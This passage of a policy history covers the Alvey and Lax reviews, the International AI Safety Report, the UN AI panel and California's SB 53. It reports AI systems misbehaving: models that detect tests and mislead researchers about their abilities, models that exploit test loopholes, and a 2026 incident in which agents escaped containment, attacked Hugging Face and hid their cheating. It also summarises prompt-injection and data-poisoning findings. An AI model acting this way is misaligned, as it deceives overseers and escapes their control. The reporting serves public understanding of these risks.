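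Some of those methods have roots in research that Lighthill had viewed favourably. He classed networks of artificial neurons under the study of the brain, where he thought speculative theorists had a real part to play. In 1969, Longuet-Higgins and two colleagues at Edinburgh published an early network that learned to associate patterns. Longuet-Higgins also supervised Geoffrey Hinton, later a leading pioneer of neural networks, who completed his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh in 1977. Engineers now use such networks for practical tasks and neuroscientists use them as models of the brain, the kind of exchange Lighthill said the bridge had failed to provide.

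## Two 1982 reviews that expanded a field: Alvey and Lax

In September 1982, ten years after Lighthill finished his survey, a British committee under John Alvey proposed a £350 million programme of computing research that included artificial intelligence. In December, an American panel under the mathematician Peter Lax asked the US government to give university scientists access to supercomputers, the fastest computers of their time. Both governments provided funding in response.

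### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign observers to Tokyo to hear its plans for a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used valves, transistors, integrated circuits and then much denser chips. The ministry wanted to spend ten years and about £700 million developing a machine that worked on many parts of a problem at once, accepted speech and used artificial intelligence. Britain sent six observers, including Roger Needham, who had mostly supported Lighthill in 1973.

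They came home to a dispute over research funding, which Keliher (1987) reconstructs in *Policy-Making in Information Technology* from interviews with 61 people. A month before the Tokyo meeting, the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), formerly the Science Research Council, had forecast a 25 per cent cut in its support for microelectronics research over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas, who worked at a SERC laboratory, decided to resist the cut by proposing a large national programme. They modelled it on ESPRIT, a European scheme for joint research by companies that was then taking shape. Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski, a logician at Imperial College, were already lobbying Clarke's committee for a special programme in AI.

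The Japanese plans gave all of them a much better argument. In January 1982 Clarke chaired a four-day workshop, attended mainly by academics and officials. It proposed spending £250 million over five years, with AI as the single focus. Later that month the Tokyo observers reported to senior people from the main British computing and electronics firms. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, told the meeting that government laboratories could not solve the industry's problems and that he wanted a partnership with private firms. The firms asked for a committee of inquiry. Executives from GEC and Ferranti suggested that Alvey, a British Telecom engineer who had long worked on defence equipment, should chair it, and Baker agreed.

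The Fifth Generation project therefore explains when ministers commissioned the review better than it explains why anyone wanted one.

### What Alvey's committee proposed

The committee began work in April 1982 and included people from GEC, Plessey, ICL, Inmos and Logica, all firms with a stake in the result. It had no university member until the day after its first meeting, when Needham received an invitation. Like the workshop, it proposed research that companies and universities would carry out together before competing to sell products. But it spread the money more widely, as Keliher's figures show (in millions of pounds over five years):

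| Area | January workshop | Alvey committee |
|---|---|---|
| Very large-scale integrated (VLSI) chips | 65 | 90 |
| Computer-aided chip design | 45 | 25 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 |
| Intelligent knowledge-based systems | 30 | 26 |
| Demonstration projects | 30 | 58 |
| Man–machine interface | 5 | 44 |
| Other | 45 | 39 |
| Total | 250 | 352 |

"Intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS, was another name for AI. Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*, explains that leading AI academics had coined it to avoid association with Lighthill's verdict and with "expert systems", the looser label of the day. The workshop had given IKBS and its demonstration projects £60 million, nearly a quarter of the total, but the committee gave IKBS 7 per cent. That figure understates AI's share, because the committee's demonstration projects could also use AI and some work on speech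 and images came under the man–machine interface. Even so, the chip and software companies had taken over a programme that began as a plan for AI.

The committee did little to measure the need for any of this. It took evidence from 115 organisations, of which 50 were universities, polytechnics or their computer centres and only three were large users of computers outside the industry. Its report had no cost–benefit analysis. According to Ostler (1990) in *The Alvey Programme*, Alvey wanted to start from the market but gave up after arguing for it for about an hour at the first meeting. The report's chip section was largely an edited version of a draft for ESPRIT.

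### Why a sceptical government agreed

Margaret Thatcher's government had come to power opposed to picking industrial winners, but Alvey asked it to pay about two-thirds of the cost of a programme built around a few chosen technologies. He wanted the state to cover 90 per cent of the cost of industrial projects whose results had to be widely shared, and half the cost of the rest. The Treasury offered 60 per cent overall. One official remembered Thatcher's answer as "fifty or nothing". She telephoned Lord Weinstock, the head of GEC, for evidence that companies would lend staff to the programme.

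On 28 April 1983, ministers announced that they had accepted the programme but would pay only half the cost of companies' work, while still paying the full cost of universities' work (Hansard, 1983). The government's share came to about £200 million, with £110 million from the industry department, £50 million from the SERC and £40 million from the Ministry of Defence. Opposition peers complained that this was £34 million less than Alvey had recommended, and that small firms would struggle to find their half. When Lord Avebury asked how much Japan was spending, the minister was sure the sum was "fairly substantial" but had no reliable figures beyond those in the report.

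Much of the money might have gone to computing even without the report. The government said the programme would not add to its existing spending allocations for the next few years. The defence ministry had been planning its own chip programme and agreed to merge it with Alvey's. In December 1982, before ministers had decided on the report, the education department promised more money for training and research in information technology, according to a written answer in Hansard.

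Rival firms were much less likely to collaborate on this scale unprompted. British companies had seldom shared research, and Thatcher doubted that a Japanese practice would suit them. The committee gave her a plan that the largest firms had written and would help to pay for. Getting these firms to collaborate was probably the report's main effect, though one civil servant thought the companies would have done the chip research anyway.

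### What the evaluators found

Brian Oakley, the SERC's secretary and a member of Alvey's committee, ran the programme until 1987. It started more than 300 projects, almost 200 of them with both university and company teams. The government paid researchers from Manchester and Sussex universities to study the programme as it ran. Cunningham and Gök's *The Impact of Policies to Support Collaboration* summarises the researchers' official evaluation of 1991, which found that the benefits outweighed the costs for most academic teams and about three-quarters of the industrial ones. It also found that the programme had strengthened the research community and its links with industry, but that companies had learned more from academics than from one another.

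Georghiou, one of the evaluators, writes that the programme largely met its technical aims, but the overall conclusion was downbeat because GEC, Plessey and the other leading firms were losing ground. Both findings can be true, since a team can gain from a project while its company fails for other reasons. The evaluators concluded that support for research at this early stage was necessary but not sufficient to make an industry competitive. Oakley, in *Look Back in Alvey*, agreed that few commercially successful products had followed, and blamed high interest rates for holding back investment. Ostler, who had worked in the government office that succeeded Alvey's, was harsher, noting that Britain had less of a VLSI industry than when the programme began.

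AI researchers gained people and projects but also suffered from the programme's preference for British hardware. Oakley ordered a new, untried British computer from GEC in bulk for them, and later called this an expensive mistake. Georghiou reports that an obligation to use British hardware delayed one project, and that someone likened the machine to a Trabant and its American rival to a Ferrari.

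Georghiou also credits the programme with some longer-term benefits. He describes a project on mobile information systems by the radio company Racal as an important step towards Vodafone, the mobile telephone service Racal launched in 1985. This seems generous, because in November 1983 the government had announced only a preliminary study for the project (Hansard, 1984).

In the same debate Lord Flowers, who had commissioned Lighthill's report as chairman of the research council, said he was enthusiastic about Alvey but had reservations. He thought the programme pushed technology at users without finding out what they wanted, and that the defence staff who dominated its chip work might misjudge commercial markets. The chip plans support his criticism, because Alvey's committee had chosen custom chips over the standard ones that Japan was selling in huge numbers. As a result, Inmos, which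 made standard chips, barely took part.

The committee was right that computing would matter enormously and that British firms were in trouble, but wrong about the particular threat. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s after building parallel computers for logic programs, and industry made little use of them because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. By then the British government had lost interest too. A follow-up committee asked for $1.5 billion, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*, but Ostler put the successor programme's budget at less than £60 million over three years, at most half of Alvey's yearly rate.

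### The Lax panel's evidence

The American review began in April 1982, when a committee that coordinated the work of the NSF and the Defense Department asked for a workshop on large-scale computing. The Energy Department and NASA cooperated. Lax, a professor at New York University and a member of the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, led a panel of 15 scientists and engineers. More than 100 people attended the workshop in June. The resulting *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) is dated 26 December.

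The panel's strongest evidence was that universities had lost access to advanced computers. The NSF had ended its programme for university computing facilities in 1972, and at about the same time IBM stopped giving universities generous discounts. No American campus had the CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, although researchers at several foreign universities could use one. By 1982 only two American universities had supercomputers. The weapons laboratories had them, as did a few government centres for subjects such as fusion and weather, and the panel cited these centres as proof that scientists could share such machines over a network.

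It also reported that engineers had used the machines to design the wings of the Boeing 767 and the Airbus 310, and that one wing section designed by computer had 40 per cent less drag than earlier designs based on experiments. Simulating a whole aircraft would take a computer about 100 times more powerful. Physicists needed more computing power to study turbulence, cracks in metals and the flow of oil underground.

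However, researchers bought little of the supercomputer time that a few commercial bureaus already sold, and some machines were underused. The panel blamed lack of money, the apparent cost and poor networks. The unmet demand was therefore largely for computing that somebody else would pay for. Pierce's committee had dismissed similar evidence about translation, but Lax's panel had a better reply. A supercomputer served researchers in many fields, and a scientist who paid for it from an individual grant would have to give up staff.

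Other experts doubted that many scientists needed such machines. A National Academies panel judged that a minicomputer, with an added arithmetic processor if needed, was the most cost-effective choice for the vast majority of scientific computing. Only very large jobs justified the biggest machines. Lax's panel partly agreed, since it also asked for smaller specialised equipment.

### From the report to the centres and the network

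Lax's panel recommended a national programme with four parts:

1. access to supercomputers for researchers, through fast networks;
2. research on the software and mathematical methods needed to use them;
3. training;
4. research towards much more powerful machines than the market would produce.

The Lax report deliberately gave no budget and did not assign tasks to particular agencies. It offered three options for widening access to supercomputers: expanding existing centres, putting machines in more government laboratories, or creating regional centres at universities. It described the first as the quickest and perhaps the cheapest.

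In January 1983 the government formed a panel of officials from several agencies to recommend what, if anything, it should do. Working groups on access, procurement and research followed, according to the papers printed with FCCSET's *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers* (1983). In 1984 the NSF began buying time on existing machines for university researchers. It then chose the more ambitious option of setting up five new centres, at or near Cornell, Illinois, Pittsburgh, Princeton and San Diego. In 1986 it linked them through a network, NSFNET.

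Scientists had been asking for the centres before the Lax panel met, although *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* repeats the usual view that the panel's report launched them. An NSF advisory group on physics had reported on the shortage in March 1981, and several universities had bought or were considering supercomputers, some of them applying for federal help. Lax's panel, which had the formal backing of four agencies, combined separate complaints from physicists, engineers and oceanographers into one request. The NSF would probably have paid for some access without the report, but perhaps field by field, as other agencies had done.

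Some of the advocates later ran the centres. Kenneth Wilson, a panel member who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1982, became director at Cornell. Larry Smarr, who wrote "The Supercomputer Famine in American Universities" for the panel, became director at Illinois. They had an interest in the result, but anyone could check their evidence by counting the universities that had machines.

The panel's forecast of need was mostly right. Thousands of researchers used the centres, and companies wanted still more power. *Industrial Giants Ask Researchers To Build Better Supercomputers*, in The Scientist, reports that a Ford vice-president told a Cornell conference that the Cray, the leading supercomputer, was too weak "by a factor of 100". The panel also foresaw that later machines would combine thousands of processors, but not that many of these would be cheap ones developed for ordinary computers.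 Much of the improvement therefore came from the commercial market the panel distrusted.

The network, NSFNET, mattered more than the centres. The panel wanted it to let scientists use distant machines and share results, and researchers soon used it heavily for email and exchanging files. It became the main American backbone of the internet and remained so until 1995. The panel deserves some credit for insisting on a network open to every discipline, though it did not expect the network to grow this large.

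### Foreign rivals and waiting users

Lax's panel also argued from foreign competition. It warned that Japan was planning a machine a thousand times faster than existing ones by 1989, in a project that would cost about $200 million, and contrasted this with American spending of $20–40 million a year on developing advanced supercomputers. But the Japanese figure covered the whole project and averaged less than $30 million a year through 1989. Japanese companies were also spending their own money, so the threat was real, but the figures did not show that Japan was outspending the United States. The panel even cited Britain's plans to connect its scientists to supercomputers as a reason for America to act.

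Still, the shortage at the universities would have justified the centres even if Japan had done nothing. Alvey's programme had no justification apart from Japan, because his committee had not established what customers wanted.

The two arguments also implied different tests of success. The NSF could meet a shortage of computers by buying computers and connecting people to them. The British government had promised its industry "secure access" to the new technology and to the products on which future prosperity depended, and it could not achieve that by funding research when the firms it supported were failing to turn the results into sales. American supercomputer makers were vulnerable too. In 1989 Control Data, one of the two companies that dominated the market when the panel met, closed its supercomputer business. It had supplied the centre at Princeton, which lost its NSF funding soon afterwards.

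## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has dozens of sponsors and makes no proposals, whereas Alvey and Lax each wrote for a government that could fund what they proposed. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Three editions and two shorter updates have appeared since, all under the same chair.

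### The commission after Bletchley

The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Lighthill had never worked on AI, and two members of Pierce's committee had lost faith in machine translation. Bengio worked in the field he was reviewing, expected it to keep advancing and feared where it might lead, so the governments had a fair idea of his leanings before he started.

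Britain ran the secretariat from its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, with a smaller team at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. A writing group drafts the chapters, and senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel comment on them. For the first edition, 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated one member of the panel. Some chose officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department and Angela McLean, Britain's chief scientific adviser. Others chose academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

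The nominees advise, but the writers have full discretion over the text. Britain agreed at the outset to give the scientists complete independence. Each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it.

The International AI Safety Report has a mandate to summarise existing research without recommending policies. It therefore covers what AI can do now, what it may do next, what harm could follow and which technical safeguards exist. It leaves governments to decide how much risk to accept and what to spend on reducing it.

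### Three editions and two updates

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. It covered only "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its 75 contributors had about six months to produce it. They described systems that could hold long conversations and write short programs, whereas five years earlier the best could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. The computing power used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year. The contributors sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks such as job losses or dependence on a few companies. They found that no known safeguard gave strong assurance against harm, and that people could usually get round the existing ones with low to moderate effort.

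The first full edition, with 96 contributors, followed in January 2025, and the governments discussed it at a summit in Paris the next month. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described rapid gains on tests of science and programming, many of which came from letting a model use more computing power while answering to work through a problem in steps. Scams, fake sexual images and biased output were by then well-established harms. The report also stressed that tests of AI models are mostly spot checks, that companies know far more about their models than governments do, and that competition may lead both to neglect the risks.

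Bengio then gave up on a purely annual timetable. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of two "Key Updates", explained in October 2025 that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. Several models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best could solve over 60 per cent of the problems in a standard collection of real software faults, up from about 40 per cent in late 2024. A few laboratory studies had found models that recognised when researchers were testing them and gave misleading answers about their abilities or training. Overall employment and wages had changed little.

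The second update, in November, covered safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). Because every safeguard has weaknesses, developers were combining them by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring use after release. In developers' own tests, an attacker who hid instructions in a model's input still succeeded about half the time if allowed ten attempts. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could cause a model to behave in unwanted ways in response to a particular phrase. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and alter it. Researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge from such models, but further training on fewer than 100 examples could restore it. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing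 the risks of their most capable models, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 before a summit in India, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and dropped the chapters on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. Its main new concern was an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release did not reliably predict how a model would behave in use. Models were also distinguishing tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

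The successive editions also record how the evidence on the same risks changed:

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks | AI had exploited some flaws on its own and, with human help, found an unknown one in widely used software | An AI agent found 77 per cent of the flaws in a competition; criminals and state-linked groups were using AI |
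| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems added to the risk | One system sometimes planned better than experts with internet access | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out helping novices |
| Loss of control | Broad agreement that current systems lacked the ability | The same, with modest advances in relevant abilities | Current systems still lacked the ability, but more of them exploited loopholes in tests |

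### How the writers handle disagreement

The contributors disagree about a great deal. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, has warned that people may lose control of AI altogether, while Arvind Narayanan, another adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, expect it to change society gradually, as other technologies have. The report mainly presents the range of opinion. The 2025 edition says progress over the coming months and years could be anything "from slow to extremely rapid". It also says some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe.

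A range this wide reflects the field honestly but gives a minister little guidance. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two over the next few years. Specialists in AI forecasting put it at 20 per cent, and "superforecasters", generalists with a good forecasting record, put it at 8 per cent. The OECD supplied four scenarios for 2030. In the first, progress stalls and AI remains unreliable on tasks longer than a few hours. In the second, progress slows and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, progress continues and AI does many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work in general. The report calls all four plausible and gives no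 odds.

The International AI Safety Report helps readers judge the quality of its evidence. Its chapters list gaps in the research, and its references mark with an asterisk any work that an AI company published or that the company's employees mostly wrote. The asterisks are useful because much of the evidence on safeguards comes from the companies that sell the models.

Bengio calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first, because AI can acquire an ability within months and researchers need longer to study its effects. The idea describes the choice well but does not help anyone make it. That would require weighing how bad each mistake would be, which the report's mandate does not allow.

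### Evidence that dates quickly

The January 2025 edition was already out of date when it appeared, because it covered only evidence published before 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, which did far better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests, including an abstract reasoning test that Bengio said he had until recently thought was out of reach. He added a note at the front warning that AI had gained new abilities since the text was finished.

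The report's lists of what AI cannot do have held up worst. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematical problems "that require novel insight". In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had found with the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the early work, so the insight was not entirely the AI's, but the statement had held for less than ten months. The forecasts in the same edition did little better. Experts had given even odds that AI would score 55 per cent by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics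 test. According to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), models had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath by September 2026.

Both full editions also list multi-day projects among the things AI could not carry out alone. The usual measure is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. For software, this was just over two hours in the 2026 edition. That edition cited a study in which the length doubled about every seven months (at a stricter success rate of 80 per cent), which would give six or seven hours a year later. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from the evaluation organisation METR, reported up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR had switched to new and harder tasks, so the figures are not strictly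 comparable, and a system that fails half the time still needs supervision. If METR's pace held, AI would reach month-long software tasks in the second half of 2027. The OECD had expected AI to reach them by 2030, and only if progress stayed rapid.

The statements on loss of control are harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues defined it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it, and wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the agents had escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. People did stop the agents, so the report's statement still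 holds under its own definition. A United Nations panel that Bengio co-chairs used a looser definition, under which control is lost when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The incident came much closer to meeting that definition. Whether ALPAC's forecast was right similarly depends on the definition of "useful".

One of the forecasts may have been too high. In 2025 Bengio expected that, on current trends, some models would by the end of 2026 use about 100 times as much training computation as the largest models of 2023. Outside estimates put those 2023 models at a few times 10^25 operations, so the forecast implied well over 10^27. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the world, with less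 than 10^26 operations. Another company may have come nearer to the forecast. Still, leading models needed less computation than forecast and could do more than expected.

The report's errors about AI's abilities were all underestimates, and its method helps to explain why. Its writers could say that "most experts agree" only after most experts had seen the evidence, and they then needed months to draft, review and publish the text. Lighthill underestimated machines because he trusted his own argument, whereas Bengio's contributors did so because they summarised the literature faithfully while the field moved on. They acknowledged the problem, calling their work a static snapshot of a fast-moving field.

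### Objections and replies

Panel members could record views that differed from the final text of the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, made the only formal dissent, objecting that the report's tone was "excessively negative". He feared readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then pay less attention. He also wanted more on education, democracy and human rights.

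The interim report already stated that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. The 2025 edition added a warning against fatalism and a key finding that begins "AI does not happen to us". The series later moved the other way on his second point, narrowing its scope in 2026. Bengio and colleagues justified this partly by saying that uncertainty was greatest at the frontier, and partly by pointing to the new UN panel, which would cover the wider effects. Events since then do not support the complaint about tone. If anything, the interim report proved too reassuring about cyberattacks and autonomous agents.

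Other critics could object to the companies' role. Bengio kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited their evidence for the next edition because they had driven most of the progress in AI and done much of the research on safeguards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers in 2025, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. This is a reasonable compromise because reviewers can correct mistakes without controlling the conclusions, but the writers still rely on what the firms choose to disclose.

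Bengio responded to criticism that the report was too slow by introducing the Key Updates, which shortened the gap between publications from about a year to a few months. He has not tried to give the report power over policy, since that would break its mandate. In an interview at the 2026 launch, published in Transformer as *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The headline quoted him as saying that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

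### What the governments did with it

Governments have used the report mostly for discussion. Each full edition was timed for a summit, and ministers from Britain, France, South Korea and India have contributed forewords. Researchers who met in Singapore in 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research took the January edition as their starting point, and the frontier AI working group commissioned by California's governor also drew on it.

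The report is much harder to connect with a law or a budget. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues noted that a few jurisdictions were turning practices such as company safety frameworks into legal requirements, but they claimed no credit. Companies had begun publishing such frameworks before the report's first full edition, and legislators could read the frameworks directly. The influence of a research summary is also unusually hard to trace, because anyone it persuades can cite the original studies instead.

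A government can take part in the international report and endorse it without accepting any duty to respond. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names the country's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national research agency, lists the Australian organisations that contributed, and notes that the international report makes no specific policy recommendations.

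Even so, the United States withdrew. It had a nominee in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. The online summary *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts the number of nations at 29, down from 30 the year before. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is the only one missing, and China stayed. American academics and companies still contributed, so the report lost an official sponsor but little expertise. Support had also weakened at the Paris summit in February 2025, where both the United States and Britain, the report's main backer, declined to sign the closing declaration.

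### The UN panel and the IPCC

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a second body with a broader remit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all regions, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its seven themes include the economy, human rights, child safety and the uses of AI in health and farming, so the report covers benefits as well as risks. The panel restated the evidence dilemma in its press release (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

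The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September, about two months after it happened. The panel released it unedited so that world leaders in New York could have it that week. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio listed three conditions for losing control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had occurred together in a real system. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had failed, but the panel thought it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

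A short brief on one event is less likely to become outdated, because the facts of a past incident do not change when a better model comes out. It is also closer to advice. The panel pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine, and one member, Qinghua Lu, said "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones." Two days later, Bengio told the Security Council that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions to the risks they admitted. When a chair campaigns, the findings become better known, but governments that dislike them have a reason to dismiss the science as the chair's opinion.

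People often compare both bodies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. All three summarise research without prescribing policy, but they differ in who controls the text and who receives it.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Countries at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Two UN agencies, 1988 |
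| Control of the text | Chair and independent writers | The 40 panel members | Scientists write; governments approve the summary line by line |
| Timetable | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs on single topics | Full assessments every five to seven years |
| Main forum | AI summits | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN climate treaty talks |

Line-by-line approval is slow, and critics say it waters down the wording, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dispute the science when negotiations begin. The International AI Safety Report avoids the delay and the bargaining, but no government has formally approved its findings. The IPCC also regularly informs talks under a treaty, while neither AI body has a treaty to inform. Countries signed the UN climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first assessment, and in 2015 they asked the IPCC to study the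 effects of 1.5°C of warming for use in their talks.

The IPCC can also be more exact about uncertainty. It uses fixed terms, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent, and can base them on long records and physical laws. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI abilities grow, so the International AI Safety Report relies on what most or some experts think. The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. A climate assessment from 2021 is still broadly sound, whereas a list of AI's limits from early 2026 was wrong by the end of the year.

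## AI reports commissioned by a single government

The International AI Safety Report leaves decisions to governments, which don't have to respond. A government that orders its own report usually wants advice and can act on it, although it may need a legislature or another department to do so. The US State Department, the British government and the governor of California each ordered such a report on AI between 2022 and 2024. Australia ordered another in September 2026, after an AI agent entered a government website without permission.

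### California's working group

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected in part that a rule based on a model's size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He then asked three people for a report on how the state should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

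Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, collected comments and finished it in June. They drew on existing research and on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy policy. They argued that the science of testing AI was too immature to supply the kind of proof that randomised trials give medicine, so lawmakers should also use simulations, forecasts and historical cases, and should pass rules that produce better evidence. This partly answers Bengio's evidence dilemma, because a government can learn more by requiring companies to disclose what they know, without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

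Bommasani and colleagues described their approach as "trust but verify" and set out eight principles. They took no position on any bill and did not cover jobs or the environmental effects of data centres.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, the bill that became law, in January 2025, five months before the final report. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the duties to publish safety information and report incidents were added by amendments on 5 September, eleven weeks after the report. The comparison below uses the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

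| Subject | Working group's principles | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Developers should disclose more about their data, safety practices, testing and effects on users | Large developers publish a safety framework and must follow it. Every new frontier model needs a public report, which for large developers includes risk assessments. Training data stays private |
| Outside checks | Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators | Large developers describe how they use outside evaluators but need not hire any. Evaluators get no protection |
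| Whistleblowers | Clear protection | Developers may not retaliate against staff who handle the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must offer an anonymous channel |
| Incidents | A system for reporting harm after release, with existing regulators acting on the reports | Developers report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger |
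| Coverage | Thresholds that suit the purpose of each rule, with a way to revise or replace them | Models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. "Large" developers have revenue above $500 million. State officials advise on updates every year |
| Penalties | None among the eight principles | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Public computing | None among the eight principles | A plan for a state computing cluster, if the legislature funds it |

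SB 53 does more for trust than for verification. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the legislature dropped the mandatory audits and "kill switch" included in earlier proposals. The leading developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The law makes this mandatory and lets the state fine large companies that break their frameworks, but each company still writes its own.

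SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than the principle set out by Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted to learn about harm as it arose in practice. The duty covers only "critical" incidents, which involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single event. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will see only an anonymized yearly summary.

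The law's threshold of 10^26 operations may become outdated fastest. According to Kaplan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less. The law also counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total. A model that stays below the threshold is not a frontier model under the law, however capable it is, so its developer does not have to publish a report on it or disclose incidents involving it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that lawmakers might have to replace the measure as well as the threshold. The first official advice on the subject is due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the definition.

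### How much the California report changed

The legislature and the governor both acted on the report. The Senate gave its final approval to SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, less than 15 weeks after the report came out. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

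The bill's text is good evidence of the working group's influence. The legislature named the group in the opening findings and repeated five of its eight principles there almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had listed whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public information as the key instruments of transparency, but the legislature left out only third-party evaluation.

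SB 53 borrows wording from the report, but its ideas may have come from elsewhere. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, so the legislature had wanted a law of this kind before the group existed. Advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, had sponsored the new bill. Its supporters still needed the governor's signature, and quoting his own experts was a sensible way to get it. Without the report, Wiener would probably have tried again, but legislators would have known less about what Newsom would accept. The report most likely settled how strict the law would be and made it possible to pass one in 2025.

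### The State Department and Gladstone AI

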